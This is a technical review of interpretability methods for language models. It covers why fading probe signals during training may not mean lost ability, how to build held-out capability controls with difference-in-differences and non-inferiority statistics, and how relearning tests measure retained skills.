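| Pythia-6.9B, 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

Counting only repaired errors overstates the method's benefit, because steering towards a wrong probe answer can make a correct output wrong. At step 8,000, steering Pythia-1.4B with the probe's target lowered its accuracy on all prompts from 25.5 to 23.8 per cent. At the end of training, the same procedure raised it from 32.3 to 75.3 per cent.

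The probe's target may have become more useful because the probe picked the right word more often, or because the model became easier to steer. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their saved totals cannot separate these explanations, but the totals do set a minimum for how often the probe was wrong. When the probe picks the right word, steering towards its target is the same as steering towards the true target, so the whole difference between the two comes from errors on which the probe was wrong. At step 8,000, the true target repaired 183 more errors in Pythia-1.4B than the probe's target did, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 183 of the 298 errors. By the end, the difference was only 67 out of 271, while the success rate with the true target had risen only from 80 to 89 per cent. Better targets therefore probably explain most of the improvement in this model. In Pythia-6.9B, success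 with the true target nearly doubled over the same period, so that model also became easier to steer.

Neither account explains how the unmodified model produces its answer. Adding a steering vector half as long as the activation may override the model's usual computation instead of correcting a fault in it. The steered layer also differs between checkpoints, and the experiment covers one synthetic task.

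The gap between probe and output can also widen while behaviour gets worse. During the reinforcement learning on code described earlier, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy with ten pairs in the prompt fell from 59 to 51 per cent over 2,400 steps. In one analysis, a refitted probe showed no clear trend, so someone relying on that analysis would have missed the loss.

### Features that only the probe reads

A probe's direction can mix information the model uses with information it doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the two for a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from 16,384. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each one aligned with the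 probe's weights, then by how strongly a small change in it affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

Removing features on both lists changed the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent of answers, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. But removing the probe-only features moved the probe's reading about five times as far as removing the shared features did. If training weakened the probe-only features, the probe signal would fall substantially with little effect on the answers.

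The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Shared features then changed 12 per cent of answers and probe-only features 8.5 per cent. Nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", so the features influence the answer but do not fully determine it.

In other cases, the probe computes something that the model has not computed. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight models the coordinates of shapes in technical drawings and trained probes to identify relations such as "parallel" or "tangent". The probes scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, but the models scored between 0.03 and 0.34 when asked to name the relation. Mistral-7B gave the same answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

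A conventional classifier that saw only the coordinates also scored about 0.7, and probes on models with random weights scored around 0.5. The relation was already available in the prompt, so decoding it from the activations does not show that the model had computed it. Pretraining made the relation easier for a linear probe to find, but the models' answers show that this fell far short of enabling them to name it.

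### An activation whose role reverses

Even when a model uses some information, the effect of that information on its answers can change sign during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, showed this with a task called indirect object identification. A model reads a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", since John is giving the drink. They measured the logit difference, which is the score for the correct name minus the score for the repeated one. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which this difference is positive, and chance is 0.5.

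Pythia-160M's accuracy fell below chance, to 0.317, at step 2,000, then rose to nearly perfect. The model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily throughout. Dahiya and Blondin found the same dip below chance in all nine further training runs they examined, which used a different random seed, data order or set of starting weights.

They then replaced the activation at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with the activation from a matching sentence in which somebody else gives the drink.

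| Pythia-160M | Logit difference, unmodified | Logit difference after replacement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low point, step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.953 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −4.123 |

Removing the original activation improved the model's performance at the low point and severely reduced it at the end. Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects (+0.920 and −4.126), so the change came from removing the original activation, not from inserting another name. Replacing activations at the first "John" or at "Mary" also had large effects, but their signs did not reverse.

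This happened because other parts of the network developed at different times. Early on, a group of attention heads copied the repeated name towards the output, while a head that later suppresses that name was almost inactive. That head gave the second "John" less than 1 per cent of its attention at the low point and 93 per cent by the end. When Dahiya and Blondin put that head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849.

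A falling probe signal therefore has no fixed meaning, even when the probed information affects the output. For example, a probe at the second "John" might detect whether the name had occurred before. If that information faded at step 2,000, the model's answers would probably improve, but if it faded at the end of training, they would get worse. This is an extrapolation, because Dahiya and Blondin fitted no probes, and replacing the whole activation does not show whether the repetition or the name itself mattered. But the reversal depends on what later layers do with the activation, which a probe on the activation alone cannot measure.

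The low point came early in training, after roughly 26 tokens per parameter. Similar reversals occurred in larger Pythia models, in OLMo-1B and on a task that compares two years. In OLMo-1B, the early benefit of replacement was only 0.045, compared with a later loss of 5.137. Individual components can also go from helpful to harmful. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes an attention head that contributed to the correct behaviour early in training, but by step 32,000 removing it improved the result.

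### Steering without a readable answer

In a binding error, a probe finds an answer that the model does not give. A model can also give an answer that a probe does not find. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf computed each vector by averaging activations over prompts that contained worked examples and subtracting the average over prompts without any. Adding the vector to the activations for a new prompt without examples often made the model do the task.

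Nadaf's decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers. Nadaf counted decoding as successful if, in at least one layer, the right token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10 per cent of cases. The study tested 12 tasks on each of six models, for 72 combinations.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
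| Logit lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected most mismatches to be failures of steering, but cases where steering worked and the logit lens did not were more than three times as common. For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens found the answer at most 5.6 per cent of the time, while steering reached 88 per cent accuracy, so the model could produce answers that the lens could not read.

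The result has plausible explanations. The logit lens was applied before steering, when the model may not have begun the computation that the function vector triggers. The scoring also differed, since steering could count as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in a short output, while the lens was scored on the correct token at a single position. Finally, the logit lens is not a trained probe, so it misses anything encoded in a form that the output layer cannot decode.

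Nadaf addressed this last limit by training a small nonlinear network as a decoder, with a control trained on shuffled labels. The decoder found the answer in five of the ten cases. Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder tried, but three of them involve naming an object's colour. Because there are so few colours to choose from, the control got the answer into its top ten about as often as the decoder did. The test therefore could not detect colour information even if it was there, which leaves two convincing cases out of 72.

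### Removing one direction does not remove the information

The usual way to test whether a model uses the property a probe reads is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether performance drops. For an activation h and a probe direction w of length 1, the deletion replaces h with h − (h · w)w. Researchers take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the property and a negligible drop as evidence that it does not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the property in place.

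The simplest case is an activation that stores a binary value y twice, as h = (y, y). If a probe reads the first number, deleting that number leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the model also relied on the first number, its performance collapses even though y is still present. If it relied on the second, its performance does not change, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model never used y.

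Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on formal tasks. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a refitted probe was still perfect. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, architecture and random seed, a refitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original.

A better test is to remove the probe's direction, refit the probe and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. The researcher then deletes all those directions together from the running model and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting one direction removed at most 4.9 per cent of the model's accuracy above chance on two tasks, tracking the parity of a binary string and combining permutations. Deleting the full set removed between 78 and 98 per cent in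 nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random sets removed at most 4 per cent.

These results show that the single-direction test can mislead badly, but they are weaker evidence of how often models use what probes can read. The models were trained to output the quantity that the probe decoded, and the tested layer was usually the last of four, where a successful model must hold its answer in a form that the output layer can use. In pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the same tasks, the procedure often reached its limit of 256 directions before the probe fell to chance, so the information was only partly removed.

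Jiang's argument also weakens some of the evidence that models do not use information that probes can decode. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read nesting depth in two-layer transformers, and that deleting the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the task. Blocking a single attention link to the most recent unclosed bracket made performance collapse, which shows that the models needed that link. But if a refitted probe could still find depth after the deletion, the deletion result does not show that the models could do the task without it.

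### Faults in interventions, and what probes still add

Causal interventions give stronger evidence than decoding about what a model uses, but they can create activations that the model would never produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, at a distance of √2 r from the centre. They found that three common intervention methods also produce unnatural activations in real networks. Some of these are harmless because the unnatural part does not affect later layers. Others activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

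In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured this risk by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models. The pathways had no effect on any of the test prompts, but could influence the answer if an intervention pushed activations outside their usual range. They then ran a method that searches for the most effective direction to swap between two prompts. On a pronoun task, with three of the four kinds of pathway, the planted pathways produced most of the effect in 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes. The distance between the altered activation and natural ones was a poor guide to which successes were false.

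In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions showed signs of this problem, compared with about 30 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B for one restricted version of the search. The low figures do not rule out false successes, because Liu and Chen's detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unnatural. They do suggest that the most obvious form of the problem is rare in interventions on Pythia. Dahiya and Blondin's main replacement also used activations from real sentences, which makes an artefact less likely than with a large artificial push.

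Since interventions can mislead too, probes remain useful for suggesting where to intervene and for checking what an intervention removed. Jiang's check requires only one more probe fit. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features using both the probe's weights and how active each feature was on real prompts, removing those features changed 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent when they selected by the weights alone. The probe contained useful information about the model's behaviour, but its weights alone did not show which parts mattered.

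Ravulapalli and colleagues used probes to steer eight models without using the correct answers at test time. They steered a model towards the probe's word only when it differed from the model's own, and accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Steering in random directions corrected far fewer errors. Disagreement between probe and model also predicted errors better than the model's confidence did, with an AUROC 0.079 higher. But it was only 0.025 better than a simple measure of uncertainty in the output, and the interval for that difference included zero. A probe may therefore add little as an error detector, even where it provides a good target for steering.

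Repeating interventions at each checkpoint can show how a model's use of information changes over training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this for subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". At each checkpoint of Pythia-1B, they replaced the output of individual attention heads with its average, or with the output from a sentence whose subject differed in number. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training.

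Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the average preference for the correct verb form rose slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48 nats, but accuracy fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent. All the errors at the end came from sentences in which the noun nearest the verb differed in number from the subject, as when the subject is "keys" and the nearest noun is "cabinet". The interventions had shown the change of route, but only a behavioural test with hard cases revealed the small decline in performance.

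## Has the ability fallen? How to build a held-out capability control

The most direct way to find out whether a fading probe signal reflects a lost ability is to test the ability itself. A held-out capability control does this by running a behavioural test on held-out items alongside the probe at every checkpoint. The choice of items matters. For example, a test in which the nearest noun always matched the subject in number would have missed the decline that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B's subject-verb agreement.

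### Why the training loss and broad benchmarks are not enough

The training loss is an average over all tokens, so losing a rule that decides only a few of them barely changes it. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a rule, and the probability the model gives the right token there falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The loss on those tokens rises by ln 9, or 2.2 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.0002 nats. Improvement on other tokens easily hides such a change. Pythia-160M's loss fell from 3.73 to 2.68 nats over the stretch of training in which Dahiya and Blondin saw its accuracy at choosing the right name drop below chance.

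Factual recall can also rise and fall as training continues. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained a pretrained model on new text for ten passes. In one version of the experiment, recall was best after the seventh pass.

Broad benchmarks hide losses because gains on some items cancel losses on others. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed version that stores the weights less precisely. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

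Averaging over many abilities has a similar effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on subtly harmful advice and tested them on seven traits. In a preliminary run, two traits shifted clearly while the overall score did not change.

### Writing the test items

Before anyone looks at the probe's results, the researcher should first define the ability precisely enough to settle which items belong in the test. "Grammar" is too vague, but "choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject when another noun comes between them" is specific enough. A researcher who tries many tests after seeing the signal fall will probably find one on which scores also fell, if only by chance.

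In a preliminary run, Kaplan estimated a fall of about 18 points on one of the two traits that had shifted. Because he had picked those traits for their large shifts, he wrote new questions for them, and this time the fall was 12 points. The first estimate was imprecise, so chance alone could explain the difference, but some shrinkage is normal when researchers select the largest of several effects.

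The test items need words, sentence templates and formats that were not in the probe's training data. Otherwise the probe and the test could both depend on the same few words. Dahiya and Blondin checked for this by changing the templates and names in their prompts. At its low point, Pythia-160M chose the right name in 31.7 per cent of the original prompts, 30.0 per cent with new templates, and 34.2 per cent with new templates and new names. They also used one set of names to find the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy and another to measure accuracy there, so that the result would not be low merely because they had picked the lowest of several noisy scores.

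Items that are new to the probe may still have appeared in the model's pretraining data. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check this for pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one is grammatical. The method takes the phrase from each sentence that contains the differing word and the context needed to judge it, such as everything from the subject to the verb. It then searches the training corpus for that phrase, ignoring capitalization and trailing punctuation. The search otherwise requires an exact match, so it would miss a near copy with one changed adjective.

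Each target item also needs a matched item that shares its construction but can be solved without the property. For agreement, a target item might be "The keys to the cabinet", where the model must choose "are" over "is" although the nearest noun is singular. The matched item is "The keys to the cabinets", where using only the nearest noun also gives the right answer. If accuracy falls on the target items alone, the model has probably become worse at using the subject's number. If it falls on both, the cause may be the construction, the vocabulary or the format.

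Half the target items should have singular subjects and half plural ones. A model that always prefers "are" would then score 50 per cent, whereas it would score 100 per cent if every subject were plural.

### Scoring the answers and fixing the thresholds

A control can compare the probabilities of fixed answers, or it can let the model write freely and score the result. Researchers should do both, because the two can disagree. When Pythia-160M was doing worst on Dahiya and Blondin's task, it gave the repeated name an average probability of 0.024 and the correct name 0.012. On average, the two names ranked about 15th and 29th in the whole vocabulary. Comparing the two probabilities showed a clear preference for the wrong name, but the model would usually have written neither name.

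Scores based on text a model generates depend on how a program extracts the answer. When Singh changed the extraction rule for one model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the reported accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566 on exactly the same text, so the rule must stay fixed across checkpoints. Even then, a change in how the model formats its answers can look like a change in ability. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers helps detect this.

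A score that compares only two answers can also improve merely because the wrong answer has become less likely. Dahiya and Blondin therefore added a stricter score, in which the correct name also had to gain on a third name that did not appear in the prompt. When they disabled the attention heads that copied the repeated name, the two-answer score improved clearly in all four models they tested, but the improvement on the stricter score was distinguishable from zero in only two.

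The probe and the control should run on the same checkpoints, and the researcher should decide beforehand what will count as a fall. Li and Sreedhar's criteria for the pronoun test are a useful example. They averaged each score over three neighbouring checkpoints and counted the rule as learned once that average reached 0.8. If the score then ended at 0.6 or below, they classed the rule as displaced, or as unstable if the score was still moving by 0.2 or more near the end. They also ruled out adding training runs after seeing a result, because a researcher could otherwise keep adding runs until they got the answer they wanted.

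### Comparing target items with matched items

The difference-in-differences estimate combines the two kinds of item. If T is accuracy on the target items, M is accuracy on the matched items, and 1 and 2 are the earlier and later checkpoints, then

D = (T₂ − T₁) − (M₂ − M₁).

The second bracket estimates how much the target score would have changed for reasons unrelated to the property. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the same method to measure how well Pythia models memorised their training text. They measured how much a model improved on a batch of text after training on it, then subtracted its improvement on held-out text over the same period.

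The figures in this example are invented.

| Items (invented figures) | Accuracy, earlier | Accuracy, later | Change in accuracy | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.08 | from 9.0 to 4.6 |
| Matched | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 | from 49 to 19 |

Here D = −0.08 − (−0.03) = −0.05. The target items lost eight points and the matched items lost three, so the remaining five points may reflect a loss of the ability itself.

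This reading assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two scores would have changed by the same amount if the ability had stayed intact. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another. In the example, the odds of a correct answer fell by 49 per cent on the target items and by 61 per cent on the matched items, so the evidence for a specific loss disappears when the change is measured in odds.

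The conflict arises because the matched items started so close to the ceiling. If both kinds of item have the same accuracy at the earlier checkpoint, whichever score is lower at the later checkpoint has fallen further on every scale. The researcher can try to equalise the earlier scores by using rarer words in the matched items. If that is impossible, the researcher should fix the scale in advance, along with the other choices.

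D can also mislead when the cause of the loss affects the matched items. D exaggerates the loss if a growing habit raises the matched score while lowering the target score. In the pronoun test, for example, a stronger preference for "he" could do this by raising the score on the agree items. If the model has become worse at the whole construction, the matched score falls too, and D subtracts that real loss. Reports should therefore give the change in each score alongside D.

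### "No significant drop" does not mean "no drop"

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.80 at one checkpoint and 0.79 at a later one on the same 500 items, and it answers 12 per cent of them correctly at only one of the two checkpoints. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from −3.5 to +1.5 percentage points. The drop is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of three points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that such a result is consistent both with equivalent performance and with a test too weak to detect a difference.

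In a non-inferiority test, the researcher first sets a margin m, the largest fall in accuracy that would not matter. The test replaces the usual null hypothesis of no change with the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by m or more. It rejects that hypothesis at the one-sided 5 per cent level when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies above −m.

With 5,000 items and the same scores, the interval in the example would run from −1.8 to −0.2 points. The drop would be statistically significant, but it would also pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of two points. The two results are consistent because the ability would have declined by less than the amount the researcher had said would matter.

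A standard formula gives the number of items. If different items are used at the two checkpoints, accuracy is p at both, and the test should succeed 80 per cent of the time when there is truly no fall, then

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m².

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent success rate, known as the power. With p = 0.80 and m = 0.02, n is about 4,950 items per checkpoint. Halving the margin to one point would require four times as many items. A true fall of one point would also require four times as many, because the test would then have to distinguish it from a fall of two points.

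### How pairing reduces the number of items

Using the same items at both checkpoints makes the comparison more precise, since an item that is hard at one checkpoint is usually hard at the other. The share of items that only one of the two checkpoints answers correctly then replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. The two quantities are equal if the checkpoints' errors are unrelated. At 80 per cent accuracy, for example, both would be 32 per cent.

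| Share of items with disagreement | Items needed for a two-point margin |
|---|---|
| 0.32, if errors are unrelated | 4,950 |
| 0.16 | 2,470 |
| 0.12 | 1,855 |

The last row uses the median disagreement in Singh's 1,707 comparisons. For the middle half of those comparisons, the number of items required ranges from 994 to 3,478. But two checkpoints far apart in pretraining probably disagree more often than a compressed model and its original, because the compressed model is a close copy.

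The middle row may be a better guess. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that pairing typically halves the variance, which corresponds to a disagreement of 0.16 at 80 per cent accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how well small Pythia models agreed with their own final answers during pretraining, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and found agreement of about 0.5 at step 10,000. If right/wrong scores agreed as well as the answers did, a model with 80 per cent accuracy would again have a disagreement of 0.16. A pilot run on a few hundred items would give a better estimate for the model being tested.

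Singh uses the same formula to show that accuracy has neither fallen nor risen by more than the margin. The formula gives too few items for that two-sided claim, because the data must rule out a change in both directions and would do so only 60 per cent of the time instead of 80. The item numbers are correct for a capability control, which only has to rule out a fall.

The difference-in-differences estimate needs more data because it includes the error from both target and matched items. If both kinds have a disagreement of 0.12, ruling out a two-point fall in D takes about 3,710 items of each kind.

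These numbers hold only if the items are independent, and items built from the same template are not. If a researcher makes 4,950 items from 50 templates, 99 from each, and results for two items from the same template have a correlation of only 0.05, the test is about as informative as one with 840 independent items. Kaplan asked each question in six paraphrases, and accounted for this dependence by resampling whole questions to calculate his intervals. Dahiya and Blondin did the same with sentence templates. Adding templates usually helps more than adding words to existing ones.

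Published tests often fall short of these standards. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a margin in advance. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a three-point margin on 542 programming tasks to test whether compression had harmed models of several sizes. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was below 0.001 for the 3-billion-parameter model but 0.051 for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models, and the conclusion for those two depended on the statistical method. By the formula above, 542 tasks are enough for a three-point margin only if the original and compressed models disagree on less than 8 per cent of them.

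If the control shows no fall, a researcher also needs evidence that it could have detected one. Kaplan tested this by fine-tuning models on data with a known share of harmful answers and checking that the scores moved. He also ran each model twice to see how much the scores varied when nothing had changed. For subject-verb agreement, a researcher could briefly train a copy of the earlier checkpoint on text in which a known share of the verbs disagree with their subjects, then check that accuracy on the target items falls.

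### Why two checkpoints are too few

Thousands of items make the score at one checkpoint precise, but that checkpoint may not be typical of its neighbours. Evidence of this comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, in which Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of open models, on tasks where a superficial pattern points to the wrong answer. In one task, the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a new sum such as 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 33 instead of 8.

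| OLMo3-32B, training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion | 81.7% |

From the first two checkpoints alone, the model would appear to have completely lost the ability, but the third checkpoint shows no change from the first. The choice of questions cannot explain the swing, because the test has 494 questions and the standard error at 81 per cent is less than two points.

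Wen and colleagues tested three less interesting explanations. One was that all scores fluctuate this much, but the same checkpoints performed stably on ten common datasets, including sentiment classification, maths word problems and general knowledge. Another was that accuracy exaggerates small changes, since an answer flips from right to wrong when two probabilities cross. However, the gap between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers also swung widely.

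The third explanation was that ordinary training steps make the weights fluctuate. Wen and colleagues trained a checkpoint for one more step with various batch sizes and learning rates, and its answers hardly changed. They also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, which reduced the swings but did not remove them. The evidence against this explanation is weaker than the evidence against the other two. Neighbouring checkpoints in the table are 20 billion tokens apart, so many steps together could still have a large effect even if one step has almost none. And because averaging reduced the swings, it suggests that fluctuating weights cause some of them.

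Their explanation is that general and superficial solutions compete for limited capacity, and that which prevails depends on the text in each stretch of training. They support this with a small experiment on a single task, in which they trained an intermediate checkpoint on stretches of the original training data that had favoured one kind of solution or the other. Accuracy on the task, which has ascending answers, settled in the expected direction, whereas it kept fluctuating when the checkpoint was trained on randomly chosen text.

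The model probably scored zero here because it followed the sequence, not because it had forgotten how to subtract. That would be a brief case of displacement. The ten common datasets do not settle this, because they differ from the test in too many ways. The same sums with the worked examples shuffled would be a better matched control. Wen and colleagues did have such a comparison for their reversed-label tests, where the prompt marks positive reviews as negative, and accuracy with the normal labels was stable.

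The swings still matter for what the model learns later. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on their tasks, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same training on maths, the earlier one scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one 29.8 per cent.

Smaller fluctuations occur on ordinary benchmarks. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Scores kept rising and falling in eight of nine task categories, all but machine translation, and many single items switched repeatedly between right and wrong. Larger models were not reliably steadier. For the largest model, multiple-choice accuracy had a standard deviation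 of 2.9 points over the last fifth of the checkpoints. The difference between two random checkpoints from that period would have a standard deviation of about four points, twice the margin in the examples above.

Adding items reduces this noise only if the items flip independently. When many items flip together, as in the test with ascending answers, the researcher needs more checkpoints. Wang gives an example that compares two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on 500 software tasks. With one checkpoint from each run, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

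Wang also warns against trusting a training curve just because it is smooth. The curve reuses the same questions at every checkpoint, so it cannot show how much the scores would change with other questions. One of the tests by Wen and colleagues has this problem because it contains only five questions. It asks about a historical figure whom the model must identify from scattered facts, and accuracy swings between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints. Although they sampled 200 answers to each question, a change on one question can move the score by 20 points.

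It is reasonable to test at least five checkpoints before the probe signal falls, five after it has fallen, and as many as possible in between. The report should show every checkpoint as well as the averages, because an average can be unrepresentative of every checkpoint, as is the 54 per cent average of the three scores in the table above.

### Variation between training runs

A decline can also be specific to one training run. Van der Wal and colleagues studied ten Pythia runs of each size, including the originals, with different starting weights and data orders. Most runs of the same size followed similar curves. But at 410 million parameters, training loss jumped suddenly and benchmark performance dropped sharply in two of the ten. A researcher with only one of those two runs could have mistaken its instability for a normal effect of long training. Even runs with similar average scores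 agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on the agreement scale described earlier.

Few developers can afford to train a large model several times. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer a partial substitute. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between runs also tended to have scores that varied more between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² = 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Developers can therefore use the late checkpoints of one run to identify noisy tests, but not to tell whether the run itself is an outlier, as those two Pythia runs were.

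Heineman and colleagues also found that continuous scores, such as the probability of the right answer, were generally more reliable than accuracy. A control can use a continuous score to detect small changes and accuracy to check whether those changes affect the answers.

### When the control misses what the probe tracked

The main objection to a capability control is that it may test a different part of the ability from the one the probe measured. For example, a probe for the subject's number might lose its signal mainly in long sentences with several clauses, while the test contains only short ones. Test accuracy would stay steady, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had specialised. Wilam's tests of obligatory Python grammar may have this problem.

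Results from Wen and colleagues suggest that the problem is serious. In the tests with reversed labels, they measured how closely scores on different datasets correlated across checkpoints. SST-2 and IMDB, two collections of film reviews, had a correlation of only 0.43, although both require the model to judge sentiment. The correlation between sentiment and topic classification was close to zero. Paraphrased versions of the same collection were strongly correlated, so rewording the items adds little coverage. Wen and colleagues suspect that SST-2 and IMDB differ because IMDB's longer reviews contain more words like "happy" and "sad", which make the model more likely to fall back on the usual labels. If so, the items in a control need to vary in the cues that trigger the usual labels as well as in wording.

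A partial remedy is to use several controls of increasing difficulty, each removing another shortcut. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) does this for subject-verb agreement by varying whether the other nouns in a sentence match the subject in number and whether the verb has appeared with those nouns in training. A similar set of controls might look like this.

| Beginning of the sentence | Verb that fits the subject | Verb that fits the nearest noun | Verb that fits the first noun |
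|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
| Near the cabinet, the keys | are | are | is |
| Near the cabinet, the keys to the drawer | are | is | is |

A model that has started to rely on the nearest noun will fail on the second and fourth rows, and one that relies on the first noun will fail on the third and fourth. If accuracy falls only on the fourth row, the model may still use the subject's number in simple sentences but fail to use it when both shortcuts give the wrong answer. Longer sentences and rarer nouns can extend the series. Accuracy on the hardest items should still be well above chance at the earlier checkpoint, since a score that starts at chance can't show a decline.

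More controls require more items. A researcher can conclude that the ability has held at all four levels only if all four tests succeed. If each test has 80 per cent power and the results are independent, that happens only 41 per cent of the time even when the ability has not fallen at any level. Raising the overall figure to 80 per cent takes about 70 per cent more items at each level.

Running the probe on the control items as well can help to check their coverage. If its signal falls there as it did on the original test set, the control covers at least some of the cases where the property became harder for the probe to read. If the signal holds, the control items miss those cases, and the model's steady accuracy on them is not evidence that the ability survived. This check cannot reveal a kind of sentence that is missing from both sets.

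## Is the ability gone, or only harder to bring out?

A capability control records what a checkpoint does when a researcher tests it directly. A model that fails such a test can recover after a few worked examples or a short round of fine-tuning, so calling the failure a capability loss may overstate the damage. A model can also pass every direct test but respond worse to fine-tuning than an earlier checkpoint did, and calling it specialised may overlook that decline.

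Worked examples in the prompt can bring out a hidden ability without changing the model's weights, but a capable model can also learn a new rule from them. Fine-tuning, which does change the weights, can bring out abilities that prompting does not, but it is also better at teaching new ones. Li and Sreedhar tried to restore the pronoun rule without fine-tuning and failed, so their result does not settle whether the rule was gone or only harder to bring out.

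### Measuring how quickly a skill comes back

In a relearning test, the researcher copies each checkpoint, fine-tunes the copies on the same small dataset, and tests them on held-out items after 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps. This gives a learning curve for each checkpoint. If a model that once had the skill reaches a chosen accuracy in n_old steps, and a comparable model that never had it needs n_new steps, then

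savings = 1 − n_old / n_new.

Hermann Ebbinghaus described savings in human memory in 1885: people relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used speech recognition models to simulate children adopted abroad who lose their first language, and measured savings, or how much faster the models relearned it. They trained models on German, switched them abruptly to French, and much later trained them on German again. These models reached 70 per cent accuracy on German in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and 12.8 per cent fewer than models that had learned English before French. The two figures imply that starting with English saved less than 2 per cent, so most of the benefit came from the earlier German training.

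Linear probes detected the retained information about German speech sounds mostly in the early layers. In the last four of the 12 encoder layers, they did no better on these models than on models never trained on German. Swapping the first four layers between the two kinds of model also reduced the relearning advantage more than swapping later ones. Probing only the upper layers would have missed the retained information, even though the models had kept enough of it to relearn German faster.

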